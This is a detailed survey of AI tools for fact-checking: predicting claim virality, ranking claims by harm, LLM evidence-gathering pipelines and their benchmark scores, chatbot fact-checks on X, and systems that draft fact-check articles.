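Because a check can take days, fact-checkers also want to know how a claim is likely to spread. In Arnold's survey of 47 fact-checkers, the most popular proposal was a tool that identifies claims and shows virality figures beside them. The ideal tool that emerged from the interviews would also predict how a post will perform. Full Fact's *Report on the Facebook Third-Party Fact-Checking programme* requested something simpler, a graph in the queue showing shares over time. A fact-checker in South America explained to Sehat and colleagues that this would help because a claim that is spreading faster deserves attention before one that has passed its peak.

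Predicting spread is difficult partly because so few posts spread. In *ViralBERT*, Rameez, Rahmani and Yilmaz (2022) predicted the virality of tweets from their text and details about the post and its author. They noted that most tweets are never retweeted, which makes accuracy a misleading measure.

Much of what makes a post spread is also outside the post. *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals* (2026) points to outside events as a cause of sudden spikes. An old rumour about a politician may take off on the day the politician is arrested, which nothing in its wording would have revealed. The platform matters too. *Fractional physics-informed neural networks to model social media virality* (2026) modelled 434 posts on X, mostly about technology and startups, and warns that any change to X's recommendation algorithm may make its results obsolete. Its model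 also needs a post's final size to predict the shape of the growth curve, so it doesn't help an editor who has to estimate that size to choose between two claims.

Few studies have directly tested whether language models can predict virality. In *Reddit-V*, El-amrany, Brust and colleagues (2025) collected more than 27,000 Reddit posts and asked language models to predict which would go viral, without giving them examples. Models trained for the task did better. *Large Language Models Are Natural Video Popularity Predictors* (2025) reports a more encouraging 85.5% accuracy for a language model combined with a neural network. Neither dataset consists of claims that fact-checkers were considering, and both papers predate the current generation of models. It is therefore largely unknown whether today's models can predict which false claims will spread.

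*FakeSpotter* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) presents a program that estimates the "viral misinformation risk" of a text from features of how it is written. The program reached a macro F1 of about 0.79 on held-out texts from a labelled collection of 764. That score measures how well the program reproduced the labels. It does not show that the texts it flags go on to spread, though the word "viral" may suggest this.

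### X's Notable Post Model

The best-documented predictor in daily use is the Notable Post Model, which helps X's AI writer decide which posts to attempt notes on. X users who doubt a post can request a note on it or ask Grok in a reply whether it is true. X sorts the posts that attract such requests into four feeds of increasing size. One question to Grok can be enough to put a post in the largest feed, while the two smallest require several formal requests for a note.

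The model uses three groups of features:

- **Engagement:** views, likes, replies, reposts, quotes and bookmarks.
- **Author:** followers, posting history, verification, whether the account is a known parody, and how notes on the author's earlier posts fared.
- **Content and context:** the post's age, language, time of day and any media, plus an embedding of its text.

The system also divides the engagement counts by the post's age and by its views. For a 20-minute-old post with 10,000 views and 200 reposts, the model receives the number of reposts (200), reposts per minute (10) and reposts per 100 views (2).

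A small neural network with one hidden layer turns the features into a score. In the standard form of such a network, with the features in a vector x, the calculation is:

h = g(Wx + b), then p = σ(v · h + c)

Training sets the weights W and v and the constants b and c. The function g is a non-linear step, such as replacing negative values with zero, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The hidden layer h lets the network respond to combinations of inputs. For example, fast reposting may be a much stronger signal for an account whose last five posts received notes than for a celebrity.

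The filter learns to predict whether a post received a note with helpful status from any writer. Each feed has its own cut-off, except the smallest, where the filter is off. Miller and colleagues report the filter's results over 28 days in June 2026. Coverage here means the share of posts that were in the feed, out of all posts on X with a helpful human-written note.

| Feed | Posts | Posts kept | Coverage before | Coverage after | Median age of posts |
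|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 11,995 | 11,995 | 24.3% | 24.3% | 604 minutes |
| Large | 64,627 | 55,840 | 52.5% | 51.4% | 597 minutes |
| XL | 181,702 | 98,858 | 70.3% | 64.9% | 529 minutes |
| XXL | 682,889 | 116,649 | 73.4% | 55.8% | 185 minutes |

In the largest feed, the model filtered out 83% of the posts. Out of every 1,000 posts that earned a helpful human note, 734 were in the feed, and the model kept 558 and dropped 176. A random cut of the same size would have kept only about 125, so the model did much better than chance.

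Those 176 dropped posts matter less for X than they would for a newsroom because, by definition, a volunteer wrote a successful note on each of them anyway. If more users question a dropped post, it moves into a smaller feed and can get another chance. A newsroom would have no crowd of volunteers to catch the posts it discarded. Coverage also leaves out misleading posts on which no human note succeeded, so the number of those that the filter dropped is unknown.

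After filtering, the XL feed has higher coverage than the XXL feed, with fewer posts. The XXL feed surfaces posts sooner, with a median age of about three hours, compared with almost nine hours in the XL feed. Because these posts have had less time to gather engagement, the model makes more mistakes when assessing them.

A high score is not simply a forecast of spread. Spread matters, because a note effectively needs ten ratings to become helpful, and few people rate notes on posts that few people see. The posts the filter kept in the largest feed had on average about 12 times as many views as those it dropped. But somebody must also write a good note, and raters who usually disagree must both like it. Roughly:

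P(helpful note) = P(good note) × P(enough ratings) × P(raters agree)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. With invented numbers, a false claim about a disputed election might score 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.08, because raters split along party lines. A fake photograph of a storm might score 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28. The model would put the photograph first, although more people saw the election claim and it could do more damage. For X this is sensible, since a note that raters reject helps nobody. A fact-checking organisation can publish without the agreement of both sides, and would be wrong to treat a low score as a sign that a claim is unimportant.

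The training label may also reinforce the model's choices. When the model filters out a post, the AI writer does not draft a note for it, so the post is less likely to get a helpful one. The post can then enter the next training set as an example of one that did not merit a note. Miller and colleagues excluded their AI writer's notes when they measured the model's accuracy, but the training label includes them.

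The code is public, so a fact-checking organisation could train the same network on a different label, such as views over the next 24 hours. It would still need the data, and X opens its largest feed only to AI writers with a strong record, which includes at least 100 more helpful notes than unhelpful ones in the past 90 days.

### Ranking claims by harm

All 23 fact-checkers whom Sehat and colleagues interviewed gave priority to claims that could lead to physical harm. Few had a systematic way of judging it. Most decided case by case, often in a group chat. Sehat and colleagues therefore wrote a questionnaire called FABLE, after its five dimensions:

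| Dimension | Example question |
|---|---|
| Fragmentation | Does the message attack trust in public institutions or in other people? |
| Actionability | Does it call for action, or identify a person whom readers could hurt? |
| Believability | Is there a lack of good public information that refutes it? |
| Likelihood of spread | Do the people spreading it have a large audience? |
| Exploitativeness | Does it play on fear, or target children or the elderly? |

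The paper applies its criteria to a post, shared on several platforms, claiming that women who take a COVID-19 vaccine cannot get pregnant, and to a political candidate's accusation that a rival committed sexual assault. Neither calls for action, and both are likely to spread. The vaccine claim may rate higher on believability, and the accusation higher on fragmentation because it touches an election. A team would check the vaccine claim first if it gave believability double weight, or the accusation first if it gave that weight to fragmentation.

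The FABLE questionnaire is designed not to produce a total score, and one of the four experts who reviewed it specifically warned against adding up its dimensions. Of two health rumours, the one with more readers is usually more urgent. But no measurement can settle whether damage to someone's health matters more than damage to an election, and Sehat and colleagues conclude that people have to decide.

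A language model could draft the answers, which would help because the questionnaire is slow to use at first. Sehat and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. Some of their interviewees wanted any such tool to explain why it rated a claim as harmful, so that an editor could spot, for instance, that the model had missed an old dispute between two communities. Sehat and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the framework itself is thin, since it consists mainly of those four reviews.

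Full Fact has since used a different model of harm on AI-made content, which now makes up nearly a quarter of everything it checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (October 2026). For *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, Full Fact's study with the University of Westminster, analysts assessed 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026, which people in Britain had seen tens of millions of times. They judged that 94 were substantially false or misleading, but that only 46 of the 112 (41%) had real potential to contribute to a specific harm such as violence, fraud or damage to health. The other 66 had little or no such potential.

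These are judgements about potential harm, and the study did not try to measure whether anyone was defrauded or attacked. The 112 items are also not a representative sample, so the 41% does not apply to all AI-made falsehoods. Still, the result suggests that being AI-made, false and widely seen is not enough to make an item a top priority for checking.

### Judgements that a forecast leaves to editors

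Even a perfect forecast of spread would predict only how many people a claim will reach, not who they are. An Indian fact-checker told Sehat and colleagues that a simple child-kidnapping rumour had caused several deaths. In Full Fact's study, 39 of the possible outcomes would affect all or a large part of society. Another ten would affect a particular community, such as Jews, Muslims or trans people, eight would affect individuals in no particular group, and one threatened a specific person. An editor may reasonably prioritise a claim that endangers one family over a less serious one with a million views.

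Ranking by spread can also undermine political balance. If one party leader has ten times as many followers as another, that leader's claims will fill the top of the list. Software can count how many checks each party gets, but an equal count is not always fair. PolitiFact told Full Fact in 2020 that Donald Trump made so many incorrect statements that checking them left less time for ordinary political claims. An organisation in that position has to choose between reflecting how often each side is wrong and keeping some scrutiny for everyone, and be able to defend its choice to readers.

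Publishing a check can expose an obscure claim to people who would never have seen it. Fact-checkers in Arnold's interviews avoided shocking posts with 15 likes and messages that only one reader had sent in. Waiting for a claim to spread reduces that risk but gives up the head start that a forecast offers. An editor can start research when the forecast is high but publish the check only once the claim has clearly spread beyond the group where it began. If it never does, the team has lost some working hours. If the forecast was too low, the team starts late, and the editor still has to decide whether the claim is dangerous enough to justify publishing a check before the research is as thorough as usual.

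## Gathering evidence and reaching a verdict

When no earlier fact-check settles a claim, someone has to research it, and a language model with web search can do a form of this research by itself. The model may find evidence that an experienced fact-checker would miss if there is material about the claim online, but there may be none yet for a rumour that started the same morning.

### From questions to a verdict

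Rothermel, Braun and colleagues (2024), in *INFACT*, describe a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that works in six steps. For the minister's claim that unemployment has halved, they would run roughly like this:

1. The model rewrites the claim using its author, date and source, so that "has halved" becomes a statement about one country and two dates.
2. It writes ten questions, such as what the unemployment rate was in the month the government took office.
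3. It writes one or more search queries for each question, and an embedding model finds the five closest documents for each query.
4. It reads those documents, closest first, until one answers the question. If none does, it drops the question.
5. It summarises the answers, notes what is still missing and chooses a verdict.
6. It writes a short justification.

In step 4, INFACT accepts the first document that yields an answer, so it could take the wrong starting figure from a party leaflet before it reaches the statistical office's table.

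RealTiCheck, which Arya, Yenne and Kumar presented in November 2026 in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (2026), checks a claim against many sources. The Polish fact-checking site Sprawdzam To explained how it works in *AI szuka dowodów dla dziennikarzy. Jak wypadła w teście?* (2026). A journalist types in a claim, and the program writes five questions, partly to find evidence against it. It takes the first ten search results for each question, up to 50 in all, splits the articles into short passages and checks whether it can assess the claim from them. The journalist can limit the search to chosen outlets. RealTiCheck then reports whether the sources support the claim, but Kumar stressed that it does not call claims true or false.

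### Filters and the evidence threshold

On standard test collections, RealTiCheck reached a macro F1 of 0.81. Arya and colleagues also found that using only documents relevant to the claim improved macro F1 by 14.7%, more than twice the 5.9% gain from using only mainstream news. Doing both improved it by 19.1%.

The news filter would also exclude the statistical office's own press release until a newspaper reported it, a drawback that may not show up in an average score. Sprawdzam To points out that journalists who choose their own list of outlets run the same risk.

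After judging the sources, the program has to combine them. RealTiCheck uses a threshold, the share of the evidence that must support the claim before the program reports support. Suppose a post says that a storm has closed a bridge, and ten relevant articles remain after filtering. Four mention the closure and six describe the storm without mentioning the bridge, so the share of support is 40%. RealTiCheck reports that the sources support the claim if the threshold is 25%, but answers "no support" if it is 75%.

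A majority vote would also produce "no support", although no article contradicts the claim. Early in a story, few outlets have any given detail, which may be why Arya and colleagues found, to their surprise, that majority voting often did worse than a well-chosen threshold.

A low threshold makes it easier for a repeated mistake to pass. If the four articles all copied one news agency, and the agency was wrong, they would still count as four sources. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) found that systems that took a majority vote often amplified misinformation when misleading pages dominated the search results. Prompting the models to reason explicitly about what they had retrieved reduced the effect. A fact-checker would trace the four articles back to the agency, count them as one source and call the highways department.

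### Seven professionals and 174 fresh claims

Most tests use old claims, for which the evidence has had years to accumulate. Arya and colleagues instead hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to check 174 claims, each less than 24 hours old. They compared RealTiCheck's answers with the professionals' verdicts on the evidence available at the time.

Precision for "support" was 0.88 with the threshold at 75%, and F1 was 0.83 with the threshold at 25%. Arya and colleagues suggest a high threshold for routine work, where the priority is to avoid wrongly reporting support, and a low one for major events, where missing a supported claim may be worse.

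The "no support" answers were much less reliable than the "support" answers. According to Sprawdzam To, at one setting the professionals agreed with 84% of the "support" answers but disagreed with about seven in ten of the "no support" answers.

The F1 is also hard to interpret. The professionals found support for about 70% of the claims that the program labelled "no support" and for 84% of those it labelled "support". If these figures cover the full test, between 70% and 84% of all the claims had support. A program that always answered "support" would then have a recall of 100% and a precision between 0.70 and 0.84, which gives an F1 between 0.82 and 0.91. RealTiCheck's 0.83 is near the bottom of that range, so it does not show that the program beats a fixed answer. Its precision of 0.88 at the stricter threshold is better evidence, because it is higher than any precision the fixed answer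 could have reached.

The claims also differed from those in fact-checkers' archives, where most claims are false. If a team used RealTiCheck mainly on dubious claims, the precision of its "support" answers would probably fall, as precision does in claim matching when matches are rare. For now, the program looks more useful for finding initial sources than for dismissing claims, because claims it labels "no support" are often not false.

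### When professionals disagree

Two professionals checked each of the 174 claims and agreed on only 73% of them. A third person decided the remaining 47. This disagreement limits the score that any model could achieve.

A simple calculation shows roughly where the limit lies. Suppose every claim has one right answer, each professional finds it with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Two professionals agree when both are right or both are wrong:

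p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

This gives p ≈ 0.84, so a perfect model would match a single professional on only 84% of claims, and the final verdicts, after the third person had settled the disputes, on about 93%. The real limits may differ, since professionals who read the same articles can make the same mistake. But a model that scored 95% on such a test might have learned to copy the professionals' errors.

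Researchers can avoid part of this problem by scoring only the claims on which people agree. On the 127 undisputed claims, RealTiCheck's F1 for "support" rose to 0.87. These claims have more reliable labels, but they are probably easier too. The University of California, San Diego, announced that the program agreed with fact-checkers 87% of the time. Sprawdzam To noticed that the closest number in the paper was this F1, which is not a rate of agreement and leaves out more than a quarter of the claims.

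Disagreement among professionals can also make a model look worse than it is. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, asked three professionals to rate 188 posts from X. *Fact-check?* reports that the verdicts of Grok-3, a model from early 2025, agreed with a professional's 57.9% of the time. The professionals agreed with each other only slightly more often, 59.3% of the time. Grok-3's mistakes may still have been more serious than the differences between professionals, because an agreement rate counts calling a plain falsehood true the same as differing over whether a post is false or misleading.

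The official verdicts used to score fact-checking systems are sometimes wrong. Rothermel and colleagues examined 20 claims on which INFACT's verdict differed from the official one. In more than half, they judged that the official verdict was debatable or that INFACT had produced a valid alternative. They found INFACT clearly at fault in only six. The researchers were assessing their own system, so the exact counts deserve some caution, but anyone can verify that at least one official verdict was wrong. It labelled as "supported" a claim that Nate McMurray had voted to raise taxes as town supervisor of Grand Island, Nebraska, but McMurray served in Grand Island, New York.

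### How well models do alone

*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2024 AVeriTeC contest, which drew 21 entries. Systems researched claims that professional fact-checkers had already checked, and earned credit for a claim only if their verdict was right and their evidence was good enough. The winner, INFACT, met both conditions for 63% of claims.

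Its accuracy on verdicts alone, measured on a separate set of 500 claims, was 72.4%. That average conceals large differences between the labels:

| Official verdict | Claims | INFACT correct |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 305 | 253 (83%) |
| Supported | 122 | 91 (75%) |
| Conflicting evidence or cherry-picked | 38 | 10 (26%) |
| Not enough evidence | 35 | 8 (23%) |

Neither "supported" nor "refuted" was the right verdict for 73 of these claims, but INFACT chose one of the two for 53 of them. The minister's claim would also fit neither verdict if unemployment had halved only since the peak of a recession.

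The search contributed little to these results. When Rothermel and colleagues removed it and let GPT-4o answer the ten questions from memory, accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 71.0%. The model's training data extended into 2023 and probably included many of the claims, along with articles about them. The contest's evidence score, which compared the wording of a system's questions and answers with that of human annotators, also fell only slightly, from 33.2 to 32.0, even though the answers no longer had sources.

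The organisers changed the rules for 2025. According to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025), systems could use only open models and had to check each claim in under a minute, and their evidence was scored with a new measure that relies on a language model. Scores from the two years are therefore not comparable. The 2026 successor, *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), covered claims that combine text and images.

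Small models can also do well on the original collection. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) reached an accuracy of 76.4% with Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, by dividing the work into simple steps and searching the live web. Earlier systems with much larger models, including GPT-4o, had scored lower. But this figure measures only the accuracy of the verdicts, and the claims were already years old when the system was tested.

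Models can rely less on memory when they are tested on claims newer than their training data. *VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 25,000 claims in 54 languages, with new ones planned every quarter. In its tests, models did worse on claims published after their training data ended. A high score on an old collection is therefore a poor guide to how even a new model will handle new claims.

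VERITAS also judges separately whether the image or video is authentic, whether it shows what the claim says it shows, whether the statement is true, and whether the statement leaves out important context. Each judgement gets a score from −1 to 1, and the lowest of the last three becomes the overall score. The minister's claim might score 0.9 for truth and −0.7 for context, for an overall score of −0.7. A reviewer could then see that the figure was right but the comparison was misleading, which a single label would not show.

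### With and without a fact-checker's summary

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest tests of models on political claims, reported in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They tested 15 models, most released between mid-2024 and March 2025, on claims that PolitiFact had checked up to October 2024. For each claim, a model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or respond that it lacked information. The main comparison used 6,137 claims.

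Without search, standard models reached a macro F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3. Random guessing among the six labels would score at most 0.17. Versions that reasoned at length before answering scored 0.06 higher on average. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and the smaller GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but Google's Gemini 2.0 models did worse with search and almost never cited a page.

Scores rose most when the models received summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database. With nine summaries per claim, GPT-4o scored 0.90. DeVerna and colleagues concluded that the models mainly lacked access to the right information and could reason about it well enough once they had it.

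The experiment only weakly supports the second half of that conclusion, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When the database returned six summaries, the one about the claim in question was among them 98% of the time. A model could get the right label by recognising that summary and copying its verdict. The test shows that models from 2024 and early 2025 could reuse a fact-check when they had one, but not that they could reach the same verdict from evidence such as a statistical table and a minister's speech.

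Some of the benefit of web search also came from PolitiFact's published fact-checks. Without the database, 46% of the answers from GPT-4o's search version linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim, which would not exist for a new claim. DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news and warned that results there might be worse.

All 15 models are well out of date, so their low scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The test's design would be a problem for current models too, because their training data probably contains more of PolitiFact's archive and their search tools are probably better at finding the rest.

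### Asking a chatbot

Many people already use language models to check facts without going through a professional. Renault and colleagues counted 1.67 million English-language requests made between February and September 2025 for Grok or Perplexity, an AI search engine, to check posts on X. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

*Fact-check?* collected a sample of 47,899 such requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the 24,439 posts for which the researchers recovered an answer, Grok called 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0%, and declined to judge 2.1%. The study could not measure accuracy because no professional assessed these posts. As a partial check, the researchers put a sample of the posts to Perplexity's search model. Where that model could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of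 its "false" ones. Agreement does not establish that a verdict is correct, since both models may have relied on the same mistaken article.

Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or included a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the remaining 9.8% offered no evidence. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) proposes testing separately whether an assistant's sources are credible and whether its statements match those sources. A professional reviewing a draft could do the same, but would first have to find the sources for most of Grok's answers.

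When people ask Grok about a post, often nobody else has corrected or confirmed it. *Asking Grok* (2026) found little overlap between these posts and those that attract Community Notes. In the *Fact-check?* sample, only 3.3% of the posts carried a visible note. Grok usually replies in seconds, faster than any professional can, but nobody reviews the reply first.

### Eighty-two images overnight

By late 2026, an individual could build a much more thorough system. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes how an AI agent, a program that carries out a long series of steps without supervision, worked overnight through 82 images collected from X. Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, had tuned the agent on a couple of hundred earlier examples.

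One image appeared to show Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *San Andreas*. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox version would go on sale in June 2005. Caulfield thought even an experienced fact-checker would have struggled to find that date.

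The release date shows that the scene cannot be from 2004, but it doesn't prove the image is fake, because a real photograph could also be labelled with the wrong year. The interview counts against any picture of the two together as children. The agent also cited distorted lettering as a sign of AI generation. A reviewer has to notice which conclusion each piece of evidence supports, because a list of three good sources can make all the conclusions look equally secure.

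Another image, shared in a post, showed the wrestler and actor John Cena in a red dress, supposedly out in public. The agent found that somebody had made it from a 2023 photograph from a film set, in which Cena wore a checked miniskirt. The paper in Cena's hand, a white car and the pattern on the wall were the same in both.

Many of the 82 checks relied on older fact-checks of the same or similar images. Caulfield regards this as normal, since much professional fact-checking also consists of finding an earlier explanation. But it makes the number of images a poor measure of how many new problems the agent solved.

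Caulfield read all 82 results and judged them better than almost anyone could produce. The examples show that such an agent can do excellent research, but Caulfield published no count of errors, so readers cannot tell how often it gets an image wrong. Caulfield also says that the output still "requires human validation".

### Reasoning, access and facts that nobody has recorded

*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026), published a month earlier, describes more difficulty with a similar approach. DiResta, who has studied rumours over several election cycles, built a bot that looks for requests for Community Notes about US elections, gathers evidence and drafts corrections. Several models choose posts, write drafts and check one another's work, and DiResta approves each draft before submitting it.

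The two accounts are compatible. Caulfield's examples had left traces that a search could find, such as an old interview, a photo agency's picture or a release date, whereas election rumours often concern something that happened an hour ago in one county. A check can fail because the model reasons poorly, because it cannot open a source, or because no source exists, and each problem needs a different remedy.

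Reasoning errors occur when the evidence is available but the model misjudges it. Arya and colleagues found that RealTiCheck sometimes accepted a passage that supported only part of a claim. Sprawdzam To gives the example of a post about how many people attended a protest. The program may count an article as support because it confirms that the protest took place, even though it gives no attendance figure. A reviewer can catch this by looking for the number in the article.

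Models can also give too much or too little weight to their prior beliefs. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* tested whether seven models kept a correct belief when the evidence was misleading and gave up a wrong one when the evidence was accurate. They did so unreliably, and the results differed widely between models. Telling a model to trust its sources would help when the evidence is accurate but do harm when it is misleading. Better models can reduce such errors, and Caulfield's examples suggest that they already have.

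Even a better model cannot use evidence on a page it cannot open. DiResta found that state and local government websites often block automated visitors, as do social media platforms. The bot could read posts on X if DiResta paid for access. An election official may explain an incident on Facebook, where people can read it, but the bot has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats the information elsewhere. It then relies on a secondary source, whereas the fact-checkers in Warren's study insist on primary sources.

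Caulfield's agent had a similar gap because it could not read SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google and its partners add to AI-generated images. The Bieber image contained one. Caulfield checked a couple of other images for the watermark by hand, which took about thirty seconds. One of them showed John F. Kennedy having a back brace fastened. The watermark revealed that somebody had made or edited the picture with AI, so it was not authentic. Kennedy did wear a back brace, though, and an auction catalogue contained a different photograph of him in one.

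When a model can't read a page, a person can often get the text easily. Someone can open the county's website in an ordinary browser and give the text to the model. But the reviewer has to know which pages the model tried and failed to read, and a tool that lists only the sources it used doesn't show this.

Sometimes the answer has not been published yet. DiResta gives the example of a video in which a ballot worker seems to do something strange. A model can recognise the type of story, because claims about destroyed ballots and corrupt election workers return every cycle. But that does not show the new claim is false, since such rumours sometimes turn out to be true. Somebody who knows what happened in that room has to investigate and explain it, but on Election Day the officials who could do this are busy running the election.

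In 2020, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had a team that was in touch with officials in the places where rumours were circulating and published explanations on a website called Rumor Control. Other people and software could then find those explanations. Without such a team, a fact-checker has to call county officials directly.

RealTiCheck's "no support" can result from any of these problems. For the closed bridge, the program may have misread an article that mentions the closure, the highways department's website may block the program, or the department may not confirm the closure for another hour. The reviewer can reread the articles, open the department's website or call its press office. If nobody there knows yet, the accurate verdict for now is "unproven", and someone has to check again later.

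## Writing the verdict

A verdict can take three forms. The shortest is a label, one term from the fact-checking organisation's list, such as "misleading". A short explanation adds the reason in a few sentences. A full article also covers the claim's origin and goes through the evidence, with links. Full Fact's articles are typically about 1,000 words long, according to the newsletter News Machines.

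A model can pick a label from a list, but a reader can't learn from "misleading" alone what is wrong with the minister's unemployment figure. To write an explanation or an article, the model needs something to work from, such as a published fact-check, evidence from a search, or an earlier draft with an editor's instructions.

### Summarising a published fact-check

If an article on the claim already exists, the model only has to shorten it. Russo's doctoral thesis, *Through Smoke and Mirrors of the Post-Truth Era* (2026), compared several ways of doing this. An extractive method copies the most relevant sentences from the article, an abstractive method has a language model write new ones, and a hybrid method selects sentences and then rewrites them. Copied sentences keep the fact-checker's wording but may not fit together. Rewriting makes the text read better but can change the meaning.

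Organisations also differ in the kind of short explanation they want. In Russo's two English collections, the average explanation had six sentences at PolitiFact and two at Full Fact, so Russo also tried training models to follow each organisation's style.

To study replies on social media, Russo had a language model rewrite claims as ordinary posts, some of them emotional, and adapt the explanations to match. Human annotators corrected the results, and the underlying article stayed the same. A frightened parent asking about a vaccine might then get a sympathetic reply instead of a neutral paragraph. A reviewer would need to check that the sympathetic wording had not changed the facts, for instance by turning "very rare" into "never happens".

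Russo then built a collection in eight European languages: English, French, German, Greek, Italian, Polish, Romanian and Spanish. In some tests, the claim and the article were in different languages. Models worked from either the original article or a translation, and people rated how sound and understandable the explanations were. With such a system, a Romanian newsroom could use a Spanish fact-check to answer a local post, but someone would still have to compare the explanation with the Spanish original.

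In further experiments, the claims had no linked article, so the system had to search a collection of documents before writing. Any error in the search could then end up in the explanation.

### From ten questions to an article

*Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild* (Altoe, Pinto and Pinto, 2025) presents a system that produces a label, an article and a short summary from a claim alone. GPT-4o writes ten yes-or-no questions, five assuming the claim is true and five assuming it is false. The system searches the web for each question, skipping fact-checkers' sites and anything published after the claim. GPT-4o mini then answers each question with "yes", "no" or "unverified".

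A small classifier turns the counts of these answers into one of six labels. On political claims, 80% of its labels matched PolitiFact's or were one step away on the scale, compared with 68% for an earlier system. On a mixed set of claims from three fact-checkers, the final version scored 70%, after the researchers left out claims about images and claims that nobody could verify.

GPT-4o mini writes the article only after this, using the label and the answers as input. If the classifier has chosen the wrong label, the model will probably write an article supporting that label.

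Altoe and colleagues recruited 103 journalists online, 93% of whom had fact-checking experience, and showed them material on five claims. In 81% of evaluations, the journalists rated the system's summary at least as credible and rigorous as a human fact-checker's, and in 60% they rated it higher. Yet the journalists found the two summaries factually aligned in only 67% of evaluations. If both figures cover the same evaluations, then in at least 14% of them a journalist rated the system's summary as equally or more credible without finding that its facts matched the human's. The human fact-checker may have been wrong in some of those cases, but the ratings measure how convincing the summaries were, not their accuracy.

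Several participants also worried about bias and wanted to know how the system chose its sources. The system took 15 to 16 minutes per claim on an ordinary laptop, but it does not contact anyone for comment.

### A planner, a writer and an editor

For *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?*, Sahnan, Corney and colleagues (2026) asked four experts from leading fact-checking organisations what a good fact-checking article needs. The experts wanted it to explain the claim's origin, cover its likely interpretations, argue from the evidence to the verdict, and link to public sources so readers can check everything themselves.

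The researchers then built QRAFT, which has a planner and a writer that run on GPT-4o mini and an editor that runs on the more capable GPT-4o. A person supplies the claim, the verdict and the evidence. The planner extracts the relevant points from each document and proposes an outline, and the writer turns these into a draft. The planner compares the draft with the experts' wishes and can revise the outline up to five times. The editor then asks the writer ten questions about unclear passages and lists changes, for up to five rounds. Each article cost about six cents to produce.

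In the main test, fact-checkers rated four articles on each of 12 climate claims without knowing who or what had written them. One came from QRAFT, one from a single prompt to GPT-4o mini, one from Storm (a system for writing Wikipedia-like articles) and one from a professional. The table gives average scores out of five.

| Article by | Relevance | Comprehensibility | Presentation of evidence | Publishability |
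|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 4.41 | 3.91 | 3.62 | 3.16 |
| Storm | 3.75 | 3.50 | 3.29 | 2.00 |
| QRAFT | 4.47 | 4.16 | 3.45 | 3.25 |
| Professional | 5.00 | 4.66 | 4.79 | 4.83 |

QRAFT's planning and editing raised publishability by only 0.09 points over a single prompt. The experts found its facts relevant but complained that it did not build an argument with them. One article stated how much carbon dioxide fossil fuels emit but never connected this to the question at issue, which was whether the extra carbon dioxide in the air comes from people or from nature. Articles also repeated information that appeared in several sources, whereas a professional would have stated it once and cited them all.

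The test covered only twelve claims on one topic, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are now old models. Current ones would probably narrow the gap. The study's more lasting result may be that automatic scoring missed the problem. When another language model scored articles on the larger test collection for how well they presented evidence, it gave QRAFT 4.56 and the single prompt 4.11, whereas the experts ranked the single prompt higher.

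### Scoring a draft

The oldest automatic measures count shared words. ROUGE-1 compares a draft with a human-written reference text. Its precision is the share of the draft's words that appear in the reference, and its recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the draft. Researchers usually report the F1 score, which combines the two.

Suppose the reference reads "Unemployment has not halved". The draft "Unemployment has halved" has a precision of 3/3 and a recall of 3/4, for an F1 of 0.86. The draft "The jobless rate fell by only a sixth" shares no words with the reference and scores 0, although it may be correct. BERTScore compares embeddings instead of exact words, which helps with synonyms. But there are many good ways to write an article, and both measures can give a draft a lower score because it differs from the one in the collection.

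Other measures test whether sources support the text. FactScore splits a draft into small factual statements and reports the share that a trusted source supports. QRAFT scored 0.83 and the single prompt 0.74. An entailment score compares the draft with an expert's article in both directions:

score = ½ × (average support for the draft's passages in the expert's article + average support for the expert's passages in the draft)

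Here QRAFT did slightly worse than the single prompt, with 0.30 against 0.34.

*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes the article-writing task that CheckThat!, the yearly contest, added in 2026. Systems received a claim, the professional verdict and the evidence, and had to write an article with links. The final ranking averaged the entailment score with three others. Citation recall was the share of cited sentences that their sources supported, and citation precision also required every cited source to be necessary. Evidence coverage was the share of the supplied sources that the article cited.

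The second-placed entry contained almost no original writing. *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) describes a program that took a sentence from each source, usually the first usable one, and put "According to" and the website's name in front of it. A small language model was used only to test whether the scoring system was likely to accept the sentence. The entry scored 0.484, against 0.272 for the organisers' baseline, in which GPT-5 mini wrote articles from a simple prompt. When Galat and Rizoiu had larger language models write the whole article, their score fell, though they tried this on no more than 50 claims.

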